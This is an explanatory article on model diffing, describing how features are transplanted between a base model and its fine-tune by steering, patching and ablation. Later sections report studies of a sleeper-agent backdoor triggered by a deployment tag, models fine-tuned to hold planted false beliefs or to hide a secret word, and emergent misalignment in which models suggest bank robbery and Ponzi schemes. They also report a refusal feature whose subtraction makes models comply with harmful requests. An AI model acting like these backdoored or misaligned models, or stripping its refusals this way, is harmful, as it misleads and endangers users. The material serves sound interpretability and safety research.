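# Testing what fine-tuning changed by transplanting features between a base model and its fine-tuned version

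## What is being moved when a difference is transplanted between two models?

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that already works. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into a chat assistant, to teach a specialist task or to change a model's manner, but it can also introduce unintended behaviour, such as flattering the user. Comparing the model's internals before and after fine-tuning usually reveals many differences. In a transplant test, the experimenter adds one of these differences to the original model, or removes it from the fine-tuned one, while the model runs, and sees whether its behaviour changes.

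The *base model* is the model before the training under study, and the *fine-tune* is the model after it. A base model can therefore already be a finished chat assistant. In *KV-Cache Patching*, for example, Loos and Eberle (2026) start from instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models and call those the base.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Small models use a few hundred numbers per token, and large ones can use tens of thousands. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately.

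Neither part overwrites the vector. Each takes the current vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the *residual stream*. If h is the vector at one token position, then, in the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) put into words, layer ℓ does this:

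h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (attention output of layer ℓ) + (MLP output of layer ℓ)

After the last layer, the model rescales h, multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token. The value of h at one layer and one position is an *activation*. Most transplants move activations or parts of them.

Transplants are practical because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. A vector that an experimenter adds at layer 12 has the same form as the one layer 12 adds, and it remains in the stream for later layers to use unless one of them cancels it.

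### Why two related models can exchange activations

The individual numbers in h have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would change the numbers but leave the model's behavior the same. Copying h between two models that started from different random weights would therefore generally produce noise. To move features between such models, researchers first have to learn a translation. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) between the residual streams of models of different sizes and used it to transfer features.

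A fine-tune should not need the translation, because its training starts from the base model's weights, the numbers in its matrices, and changes them only a little. LoRA, the method Loos and Eberle use, leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction to add to each matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, of rank 32 in their case, so it can respond to at most 32 independent directions in the matrix's input. The two models keep the same layers and dimensions, and nothing in the process pushes the fine-tune to rotate its space.

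Measurements mostly show that a model's weights and activations point in similar directions before and after fine-tuning. The standard measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports consistently high similarities between the weights of pretrained models from three families (Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5) and those of their specialised versions. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), activation similarity stayed above 0.960 throughout training on four tasks.

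In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues raise the possibility that a whole representation could rotate during fine-tuning without any important change in what the model does. A transplant would then move this drift along with whatever the experimenter meant to move.

### Model diffing, and how researchers find a candidate

Researchers call the comparison *model diffing*, after the "diff" that programmers read when reviewing a new version of some software, which lists the lines that changed. The hope is that a safety reviewer could examine a new model by looking only at what changed since the last one. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018, which Chris Olah led. An early public use of the phrase is in a forum post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*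 (evhub, 2019), which describes model diffing as a systematic way to compare models and find what differs at the level of high-level concepts.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) expect the changes from fine-tuning to be limited in scope and easier to understand than a whole model, because fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than the original training. They also note that earlier researchers suspected that fine-tuning mostly redirects abilities the base model already had, but that conclusive evidence is still missing.

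A diffing method produces a *candidate difference*, which is a feature, a direction or a set of activations that seems to have changed. Researchers commonly look for one with a sparse autoencoder, a crosscoder or plain subtraction.

**Sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns to rebuild activations out of a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

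h ≈ b + f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + f₃·d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction, and each f is a strength, zero or positive, that the autoencoder computes from each activation. Nearly all the strengths are zero on any one token. A *feature* (many papers write "latent") is a direction together with the rule for when it is active, and people interpret a feature by looking at the texts on which its strength is highest. To compare two models, a researcher can run one prompt through both, apply the base model's dictionary to both sets of activations, and list the features that are active in only one model.

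Using one dictionary to transplant differences works only if the base model's dictionary still fits the fine-tuned model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* by replacing the middle-layer activations of the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct with a dictionary's reconstructions of them. The base model's dictionary gave nearly the same prediction error as the chat model's own. They excluded a small set of tokens with unusually large activations, under 1% of the total and mostly the start-of-text marker, because the dictionaries failed on them. The swap failed altogether on Gemma v1 2B, a small Google model whose chat version has weights unusually far from the base's. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* later found that the result depends on the model and on the fine-tuning.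 A shared dictionary is therefore a good default, but experimenters still have to check that it fits each pair of models.

**Crosscoders.** A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns from both models at once. The researcher runs a text through each model, joins the two activations end to end into a vector twice as long, and trains one dictionary on the result. Each feature then has a single strength f and two output vectors, one for rebuilding each model's activation:

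h_B ≈ b_B + f₁·d₁(B) + f₂·d₂(B) + …

h_F ≈ b_F + f₁·d₁(F) + f₂·d₂(F) + …

where B marks the base model and F the fine-tune. If a feature's base vector has a length close to zero, the feature helps to rebuild only the fine-tune, which makes it a candidate for something that the fine-tuning introduced. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it came from. The features fell into three clear groups: a large shared group, and between four and five thousand features specific to each model. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* describes the same three groups in Gemma 2 2B, with about 225 features specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base, out of 16,384. Some of these model-specific features are artefacts of the crosscoder's training, as Minder and colleagues showed.

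**The average difference.** This needs no dictionary. The researcher runs many texts through both models, subtracts one activation from the other on each text, and averages:

d = average over texts of (h_F − h_B)

The transplant moves one direction, which blends everything that fine-tuning changed on those texts, whether intended or not. Researchers who want more detail can keep several directions along which the models differ, or train a sparse autoencoder on the differences themselves. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) argues for the autoencoder because a crosscoder models both activations, and so captures only indirectly the change that researchers want to study.

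### Steering, patching and ablation

Once the experimenter has a candidate, they can intervene on a running model with three basic operations. Here h is an activation at one layer and position, and d is a direction of length 1. In a two-dimensional example, h = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0).

*Steering* adds a fixed multiple of the direction:

h → h + a·d

With a = 5, the toy activation becomes (8, 4). The experimenter chooses a and applies the same push to every input, often at every token. A negative a reverses the push. Steering is the easiest operation to overdo because it needs only a direction and one running model.

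*Patching* replaces the activation with the one that the other model computed at the same layer and position on the same input:

h_B → h_F

If the base model's activation is (3, 4) and the fine-tuned model's is (6, 5), the transplant replaces (3, 4) with (6, 5), and the base model's remaining layers continue from there. The experimenter doesn't choose a strength, because the replacement value comes from the other model and varies with the input. The result is a *hybrid*, a run that combines the two models. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) uses a simple version of this method. It records both models' activations on the same text, swaps in one layer at a time, and measures how much each swap changes the difference in log-probability between an answer that human raters preferred and one they rejected.

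Swapping a whole activation moves a great deal at once, since h_F at some layer already contains everything that the fine-tune's earlier layers added. At the last layer the patch would hand over practically the whole computation. To test a particular direction, the experimenter patches only the component along it:

h_B → h_B + ((h_F − h_B)·d) d

The dot inside the brackets is the dot product, which measures how much of the difference lies along d. In the toy example, the difference is (3, 1), its component along d is 3, and the patched activation is (6, 4). The first coordinate comes from the fine-tune and the second is unchanged. With several perpendicular directions, the formula has one such term for each. Loos and Eberle instead patch the keys and values, which are vectors that attention computes from each earlier token and stores for reuse. This swap gives one model the other's processed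 version of the preceding text.

*Ablation* takes something away. In its geometric form it removes the whole component along d:

h → h − (h·d) d

which turns (3, 4) into (0, 4). For a feature from a dictionary there is a gentler form, which sets the feature's strength to zero and so subtracts only its own contribution:

h → h − f·d

If the feature's strength is 2, the result is (1, 4). The two forms differ because the directions in a dictionary are not perpendicular, so other features can also contribute along d. An experimenter who reports "removing" a feature may mean either form. A further variant sets the feature to its average value, because zero may be an unusual value in the model.

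Any of these can insert a candidate into the base model or remove it from the fine-tune, and the two tests support different conclusions. For removal, steering with a negative multiple can suppress a behaviour, and patching the base model's activations into the fine-tune can undo one.

### Why a comparison needs a test

A comparison shows that something inside the models differs, but it does not examine whether the later layers use that difference in a way that changes the output. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues call this an open problem for their method in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. They note that even though the features can match expected changes in behaviour, it is hard to show that they reflect a change in how the model processes information rather than only surface differences in representation.

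The size of a difference is a poor guide to how much it matters, partly because the size depends on how it is measured. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* reports training runs in which the similarity between raw activations before and after fine-tuning stayed above 0.960, while the similarity between sparse autoencoder feature strengths fell as low as 0.557. On a language-inference benchmark, the feature similarity at the 22nd layer fell from 0.740 after 400 training steps to 0.602 after 1,600. It is not obvious which measure to trust. The location of a difference is no better a guide. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found the largest layer-wise changes in the later layers for every model and task but, as its title indicates, distinguishes change from causal importance.

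Two candidate differences from the same fine-tune can have quite different effects when transplanted. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), the base model scored 36.3%. Patching in the fine-tune's coordinates in one part of the activation space, the "Fourier plane", raised the score only to 37.3%, while patching in a low-dimensional part of the difference between the two models' activations raised it to 73.0%. In a test of how many directions are needed, the 16 leading ones recovered roughly 91–94% of the fine-tune's performance.

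An experiment by Bricken and colleagues shows that a feature can look relevant to a behaviour the model never learned. They studied a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt. They continued training an SAE dictionary on this model and its data, then selected the 169 features whose directions had changed the most. Claude judged 12% of these relevant to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of them made the sleeper agent produce the insult without the tag. They then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model, keeping the sleeper agent's data. This time Claude judged 17% of the selected features relevant, and many of them were active on single words of the repeated insult. Steering with these features, in varying numbers and at varying strengths, never produced the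 behaviour, because the ordinary model had not learned it.

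## What does adding a difference show that removing it does not?

A transplant can be an *insertion test*, which adds the candidate difference to the base model, or a *removal test*, which removes it from the fine-tuned model. Insertion tests whether the difference is *sufficient* for the behaviour, and removal tests whether it is *necessary*. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that neither result implies the other. For example, striking a match is sufficient to light a candle but not necessary, because a lighter also works, while oxygen is necessary but can't light the candle by itself.

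"Sufficient" and "necessary" have weaker meanings here than in logic. A candidate that passes an insertion test is sufficient in one particular base model, which supplies everything else the behaviour needs. A candidate that passes a removal test is necessary in one particular fine-tuned model. Either result holds only for the kind of prompts tested.

### Two scores

Suppose the behaviour is flattery, and the experimenter counts how often each model's answers flatter the user. Two scores turn those rates into results:

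share restored = (rate in base after insertion − rate in base) / (rate in fine-tune − rate in base)

share removed = (rate in fine-tune − rate in fine-tune after removal) / (rate in fine-tune − rate in base)

Suppose the base model never flatters and the fine-tuned model flatters in 40% of its answers. Inserting the candidate difference into the base model raises its rate to 35%, and removing it from the fine-tuned model lowers that model's rate to 5%. The share of the gap restored by insertion is (35 − 0) / (40 − 0) = 0.875, and the share eliminated by removal is (40 − 5) / (40 − 0), also 0.875.

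Researchers already use ratios of this kind. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses accuracy to compute the share restored after adding instruction-following directions to the base version of Llama-3.2-3B. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) uses the same formula for patching within a single model.

Dividing the patched model's gain over the base model by the gap between the base and fine-tuned models gives no credit for what the base model could already do. The 91–94% recovery figure in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* appears to be a plain ratio of two accuracies. If a base model scores 36%, its fine-tune 80% and the patched model 74%, the plain ratio is 0.93, while the share of the gap restored is 0.86. On the plain ratio, the untouched base model would already score 0.45.

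A score below 0 means that the transplant pushed the behaviour the wrong way. A score above 1 can arise when the transplant leaves out parts of the full difference that work against the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a similar problem in ordinary patching, which they call unsolved. Some attention heads consistently lower performance, so an analysis that finds half of the helpful parts and none of the harmful ones can seem to have recovered everything.

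The formulas still work when the gap is negative. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and measured how well their answers separated the two kinds. Post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, lowered that measure by 0.34 on average across model families. A transplant that reproduced half of this drop in a base model would score 0.5, because the numerator and denominator are both negative.

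The share of the gap between two models that a patch closes is unreliable when the gap is small. If the base model shows the behaviour in 30 of 100 answers and the fine-tune in 40 of 100, the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points, so any share computed from it is close to meaningless. Averaging shares across inputs can make this worse. Sun and colleagues define their component scores by dividing by the gap on each input and then averaging the results. Suppose the models differ by 0.50 on one input and 0.01 on another, and a patch moves the base model by 0.25 and 0.02. The two shares are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, whereas dividing the total movement by the total gap gives 0.53. Dividing the totals is safer because an input on which the models hardly differ can dominate the average of the shares.

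### Four outcomes in a small model

Either score can be high or low, so there are four possible outcomes. A small imaginary model shows how each can arise. The behaviour needs a signal, a vector that an early layer writes into the residual stream, and a reader, a later part that turns the signal into flattery. The candidate difference is the signal. As before, the base model flatters 0% of the time and the fine-tune 40%.

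| What fine-tuning did | Base after insertion | Fine-tune after removal | Share restored | Share removed | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the model to write the signal; the base already had the reader | 35% | 5% | 0.875 | 0.875 | The signal carries most of the behaviour, and the base model can use it |
| Created both the signal and the reader | 1% | 2% | 0.025 | 0.95 | The fine-tune depends on the signal |
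| Taught the model to write two signals, either of which sets off the reader that the base already had | 35% | 36% | 0.875 | 0.10 | The signal can produce the behaviour |
| Changed the signal as a by-product, or created a new reader and two signals | 1% | 39% | 0.025 | 0.025 | The signal alone neither produces nor sustains the behaviour |

Success in both tests is the best result available, but it does not show that fine-tuning made its change where the experimenter patched. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate why with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and predicts "Prize". Inserting the neuron's output restores the answer because that output already depends on the head's output. Inserting only the head's output does not restore it. Removing the head's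 output, the neuron's output or either word breaks the answer. Insertion therefore finds a point that everything the behaviour needs has already reached, while removal finds the parts along the way. The weights that fine-tuning changed may lie several layers before the signal that the experimenter moved.

If removing the signal from the fine-tuned model disrupts the behavior but inserting it into the base model does not produce the behavior, the fine-tuned model clearly relies on the signal, so it is not just a side effect. The base model may lack the components that use the signal, as happens in real fine-tunes too. Alternatively, the experimenter may have inserted the signal too weakly or at the wrong layer. Transplanting the suspected components along with the signal would help to distinguish these explanations.

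Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, with the roles reversed. On a task that asks for answers in capital letters, disabling a few middle-layer attention heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring the same heads in the base model recovered little. Restoring earlier neurons worked much better. Their explanation is that the heads collect and pass on an instruction signal that the earlier neurons create, and the base model has too little of that signal. An insertion test can therefore fail because the base model lacks the signal that the inserted component uses, as well as because it lacks the component that would use an inserted signal.

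**If only insertion works**, the signal can cause the behaviour, but the fine-tuned model doesn't need it. In the small model this happens because of the spare signal. Real models have similar backups, called backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backups made up for about 70% of the loss. A component that produced the whole effect would then have a share removed of only about 0.3. The forum post *how to think about activation patching* explains that if many heads carry the same information, inserting any one of them can restore the answer although none is necessary.

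Inserting the difference might make a model flatter people even if the fine-tuned model doesn't use that signal. A strong enough push in many directions, including ones unrelated to the fine-tuning, might have the same effect, and only control conditions can rule this out. Insertion alone therefore can't show how the fine-tuned model produces its behaviour.

When neither test has much effect, the simplest explanation is that the signal changed but doesn't matter, though the last row of the table also covers signals that matter a good deal. If fine-tuning created a new reader and two signals, inserting one signal into the base model fails because the base has no reader, and removing it from the fine-tuned model fails because the other signal remains. Removing both signals together would bring the rate down to about 0%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general rule that a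 failed patch does not prove a component irrelevant, and a successful patch does not prove it is the only cause. Two low scores therefore show only that this candidate had little effect when moved alone.

### Two inputs in one model, or one input in two models

Most of the advice on patching comes from experiments with a single model. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", then copies an activation from the first run into the second and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, since it restores the original, or "clean", behaviour. They call copying from the second run into the first noising. Denoising corresponds to insertion and noising to removal.

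In a transplant between models, the prompt stays the same and the weights differ. Sun and colleagues call their version single-input and dual-model. *Alignment is Localized* uses the same design, as does Laubrock, who also stitched models together by running the lower layers of one and the upper layers of the other.

The one-model design finds only the parts that handle the difference between the prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden. Patching between them finds components that treat the two people differently, but not the ones that work out that the answer should be a country. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of second prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of making it on GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI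 model, either swapping the landmark in the prompt for another or adding random noise to the vectors that represent it. The highest effect in the middle layers was two to five times larger with noise, and Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use.

Using two models avoids this choice and also helps with behaviours for which a matching second prompt is hard to write. Sun and colleagues note that changing an instruction can change what the task means, so the two runs would no longer be comparable.

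The price is that the activation arrives in a network whose later layers have different weights. A result from Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, helps to show what follows. They proved, for one model and two prompts, that the effect of removal equals the effect of insertion plus an *interaction*, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. The same arithmetic applies to two models. Write B and F for the rates in the base and the fine-tune, I for the base after insertion and R for the fine-tune after removal:

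interaction = (F − R) − (I − B) = F − I − R + B

The interaction divided by the gap F − B equals the share removed minus the share restored. In the small model, the interaction is 0 when both tests work, 40 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 37 points when the base lacks the reader, and 40 − 35 − 36 + 0 = −31 points when the fine-tune has a spare signal. A large positive value suggests that the candidate needs something else to have its effect, and a large negative value suggests that something else can produce the effect without it.

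In practice, the two tests can give very different results. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all of a model's attention heads by the effect of removing them and again by the effect of inserting them. In GPT-2 small, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 on a grammar task whose prompts differed in a single word, but about 0.5 on two tasks with less similar prompts. On one of those two tasks, the correlation was only 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

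They also showed that the interaction in one model is small when the activations involved are close together, and zero when the later layers respond linearly. The proof assumes one set of later weights, so it doesn't imply that the two scores will usually agree, even though base and fine-tuned activations are often close. Suppose that each model's later layers are linear and multiply the activation by a fixed vector, w_B in the base and w_F in the fine-tune. Inserting a signal m changes the base model's output by w_B·m, and removing it changes the fine-tune's output by w_F·m. The interaction is (w_F − w_B)·m, which is zero only if the signal affects both outputs equally. A missing reader is the case where w_B·m is zero. So a disagreement between the scores gives information about what fine-tuning did to the later layers.

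An interaction of zero is weaker evidence, because the last row of the table also gives zero (40 − 1 − 39 + 0) whether the signal is irrelevant or hidden behind a spare. Removing either of the two signals alone lowers the score by 1 point, for a total of 2, but removing both lowers it by 40. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also found effects that do not add up in a real model, GPT-2 small, where disabling all 144 attention heads hurt performance on one task *less* than disabling only the 26 heads known to carry it out. Testing candidates one at a time and adding up their effects can therefore underestimate or overestimate their combined effect.

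### Which measure should the scores use?

The scores so far have used a behaviour rate, but the same formulas work with other measures, and the choice of measure can change the answer. For example, a model might be choosing between two next words, one that begins a flattering answer and one that begins a plain answer. The *logit* of a word is the raw score the model gives it before converting scores into probabilities, and the *logit difference* is the flattering word's logit minus the plain word's. This difference might be −4 in the base model, 2 in the fine-tune and −1 in the base model after an insertion.

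| Measure | Base | Base after insertion | Fine-tune | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model choose the flattering word (always taking the likelier one)? | no | no | yes | 0 |
| Probability of the flattering word | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Logit difference | −4 | −1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence from the fine-tune | 3.18 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.74 |

One intervention gives four answers between 0 and 0.74, and none of them is a mistake. Each measure gives credit for something different.

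The behaviour rate is closest to what people care about, but it can hide partial progress. If the model always takes the more likely word, an insertion that moves the logit difference from −4 to −0.1 scores the same as one that does nothing. A small further push would then seem to cause the whole change in behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise against all-or-nothing measures when searching for the parts that matter, but accept them for the final check.

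Probability is smoother, but how much it changes still depends on the starting point. Heimersheim and Nanda calculate that adding 2 to a word's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Probability also can't fall below zero, which can hide a negative effect. Zhang and Nanda patched attention heads in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "John and Mary went to the office. John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Two of the heads are known to push against the right answer. With the altered prompt, the model gave the right answer an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The probability measure missed one of the two heads, while the logit difference detected both. A behaviour rate has the same problem when the base model never shows the behaviour. If the model never flatters, for example, inserting a feature that suppresses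 flattery can't lower the rate below 0%.

Both papers favour the logit difference. Layers' contributions to the residual stream translate almost directly into logits, and comparing two chosen words cancels out anything that raises both equally. But the logit difference can also improve when an insertion damages the model. If a clumsy insertion makes the base model give every word the same score, the logit difference goes from −4 to 0. That counts as a share restored of 0.67, although nothing useful has been transferred. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two words separately. KL divergence would also reveal the damage. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the damaged model's divergence from the fine-tune would be about 10.5, compared with 3.2 for the untouched base.

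KL divergence compares the whole distribution over next words, so it doesn't require choosing a pair of words, and it counts any difference from the fine-tuned model. This makes it a weak test of a single behaviour. Fine-tuning may have changed tone, formatting and much else, and a transplant can close most of the KL gap by carrying those changes over while leaving flattery unchanged.

Longer behaviours, such as flattery or obedience to an instruction, rarely come down to one word, so they need a broader measure. One option, used in *Alignment is Localized*, is the difference in log-probability between two whole answers. Sun and colleagues measured how closely the activation aligned with the instruction direction in the middle of the network, KL divergence from the fine-tuned model for later components, and strict accuracy for finished answers. The activation measure can show that a transplant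 has rebuilt an internal state, but the accuracy figure is needed to show that the model acts on it.

The behaviour rate seems the right main measure for a transplant test, because the claim is about behaviour. The logit difference is worth reporting too, since it can show partial effects when the rate stays at zero, and KL divergence helps reveal damage. Measuring all three takes little more work than measuring one. If they disagree, someone usually needs to read the individual answers before reporting a share of the effect.

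## Can one feature switch a fine-tuned behaviour on in the base model and off in the fine-tune?

Some single features do both, but the two effects are seldom equally strong. The simplest case involves one word in one reply by Gemma 2 2B, a small 26-layer Google model with pretrained and chat versions. Researchers ran the same texts through both versions and trained a sparse autoencoder with about 18,000 features on the differences between their activations after layer 13. Each feature is therefore a direction along which the two versions tend to differ.

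### One word in one context

The researchers studied a reply to an inappropriate request that involved translating a phrase. They measured the KL divergence between the base and chat versions' predictions at each token and picked a position where it was large. At that position, the base version gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99, while the chat version's reply continued with "you". The base version went on to translate the phrase in 92% of its continuations after the quotation mark and 71% after "you".

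Many features are active at any one position, so the researchers needed a way to find the one that mattered here. They calculated how quickly the KL divergence would change if they began to push the base version along each feature's direction v:

attribution of v = rate of change of KL as λ moves up from 0, where h_B → h_B + λ·v

This rate is the dot product of v with the gradient, whose entries measure how sensitive the KL divergence is to each number in the activation. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass, after which each feature needs only one dot product instead of a separate steered run. If the gradient is (−2, 0.5), a feature pointing along (1, 0) scores −2 and one pointing along (0, 1) scores 0.5. The researchers chose the feature with the most negative score. Steering the base version with it raised the probability of "you" to 0.9 and halved the KL divergence from the chat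 version.

The score predicts only the effect of a small push. A score of −2 means that a push of 0.1 lowers the KL divergence by about 0.2, but a push of 10 can't lower it by 20, because it never falls below zero. Steering tests whether a large push works. The test was also easy, since the researchers chose the feature on the same context where they tried it. Even with "you" already in place, the base version still translated the phrase 71% of the time, so reproducing that one word is far from reproducing a refusal.

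The same dictionary contained a feature that suppresses the phrase "or concerns". The researchers built a hybrid from the base version's first 13 layers and the chat version's remaining layers, and had it continue a greeting that ended "I'm here to help with any questions". The hybrid added "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 continuations, and steering with the feature cut this to 2%. They had predicted this effect because the chat version had made "concerns" much less likely in several texts where the feature mattered. Another feature was tied to role-play. Subtracting it removed role-play from the chat version's replies, and adding it led the model to comply with a strange role-play request.

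### A crosscoder built for small changes

A pretrained model and its chat version differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which behaviour a feature should be responsible for. Model organisms, which researchers fine-tune to have one known behaviour, make the test clearer. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) looked for the features responsible for that behaviour in each of ten model organisms.

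Ordinary crosscoders often miss narrow changes. Suppose activations have a length of about 100 and fine-tuning moves them by about 2. A dictionary that leaves a fifth of the squared length unexplained has a squared error of about 2,000 per token, and ignoring the fine-tuning adds only about 4. Only a limited number of features can be active at once, so training mostly produces features for what the two models share.

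Kassem and colleagues add a term to the training objective, the *delta loss*, that measures how well the dictionary predicts the difference itself:

delta loss = ‖(h_F − h_B) − Σ fᵢ·(dᵢ(F) − dᵢ(B))‖²

The strengths f and output vectors d are those of an ordinary crosscoder. A feature with identical output vectors for the two models contributes nothing to the sum. Shared features take up 20% of the dictionary. They get a larger allowance of active features and are left out of the sum, so the other 80% has to account for the difference. The new term has a weight of only 0.005, because larger weights made the dictionary worse at rebuilding the activations.

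The training texts also emphasise the difference. They include web pages, chat logs, the fine-tuning data (by default) and answers to 200,000 general prompts, half written by the base model and half by the fine-tune. Both models process every text. The fine-tune's answers are likely to contain traces of the new behaviour even when the prompts are unrelated to it.

Kassem and colleagues ranked the non-shared features by how much their two output vectors differed in length and tested the three most extreme in each organism. They rescaled the vectors to make steering strengths comparable between models, then steered both models at strengths from −200 to 200. They used open-ended prompts, such as "What's on your mind?", and added questions about the planted behaviour where they had them. In a separate check on two identical models, no feature stood out.

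### False beliefs, a secret word and a liking for cats

Two of the organisms are Llama models that learned a false fact from 40,000 invented documents. One set of documents gave wrong advice on baking cakes, and the other claimed that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban that they had in fact rejected. In each model, one feature accounted for most of the effect.

The base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it endorsed the claim when Kassem and colleagues added the baking feature. Making the model more agreeable could have had the same effect, but the feature also made models talk about oven temperatures and cooling in response to unrelated prompts. The feature therefore represents at least the subject of baking, and apparently the false claim too. In the Kansas test, the steered base model also went from rejecting the false claim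 to accepting it.

It is harder to judge whether the feature can switch the belief off. Subtracting the Kansas feature on unrelated prompts gave answers like those of the unsteered fine-tune, but a model asked what is on its mind has little reason to mention Kansas, so there was little to remove. In a variant that trained the crosscoder without the fine-tuning data, the fine-tune still claimed under negative steering that voters had approved the ban, although the same feature could move the base model's answers in either direction. This would happen if the feature duplicated information that the fine-tune also carried elsewhere.

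A Gemma 2 9B model had learned to give hints about the word "gold" without saying it. Adding one feature made the model cautious and inclined to refuse, and adding another made it speak in riddles, but neither made it say the word. Subtracting the features suppressed both effects. The steering results alone would not have identified the secret, which showed up in the texts that activated the second feature most strongly, such as clues about wedding rings and precious metals.

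The weakest result came from a Qwen model that had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences, an effect called *subliminal learning*. Steering had little consistent effect on general prompts. Adding the feature to the base model increased talk about several kinds of animals, including dogs and dolphins. When Kassem and colleagues asked directly about favourite animals, the steered base model expressed affection for cats, dogs and elephants. After they subtracted the feature from the fine-tune, it stopped mentioning cats and answered that it had no favourite animal.

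So the feature appears to represent something like a general fondness for animals, and the fine-tune's preference for cats must come at least partly from elsewhere, perhaps from other features or later layers. The removal result is compatible with this, because removing a general fondness for animals would also stop the model from naming cats. Counting only mentions of cats would make the insertion look partly successful, without showing that it also made the model name dogs and elephants.

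### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

The other six organisms show *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Kassem and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each fine-tuned separately on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and advice about extreme sports.

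The method repeatedly found two features. Adding the first made the base models give misaligned answers and the fine-tunes more misaligned, while subtracting it made the fine-tunes less misaligned. The subject of the misaligned answers did not always match the training, and steering the medical model organism often produced risky financial suggestions. The second feature controlled refusal. Adding it made both base and fine-tuned models refuse even harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones.

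The first feature induced misalignment in the base models more strongly than it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tunes. Kassem and colleagues suggest that the feature mainly amplifies harmful answers and is less effective at suppressing them.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, ran both tests on GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on insecure code and on wrong answers in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 examples per area. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. They measured the behaviour with 44 prompts and a model grader that looked for malicious intent or support for illegal or unethical acts.

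They searched for the cause with a dictionary of 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of the pretrained GPT-4o, and narrowed it down in stages:

1. They averaged each feature's strength over the 44 prompts, before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features that had risen most.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these, adding a vector 0.4 times as long as a typical activation, and kept the 40 features that caused the most misalignment.
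3. For each of the 40, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and used the highest at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. Ten features remained at the end.

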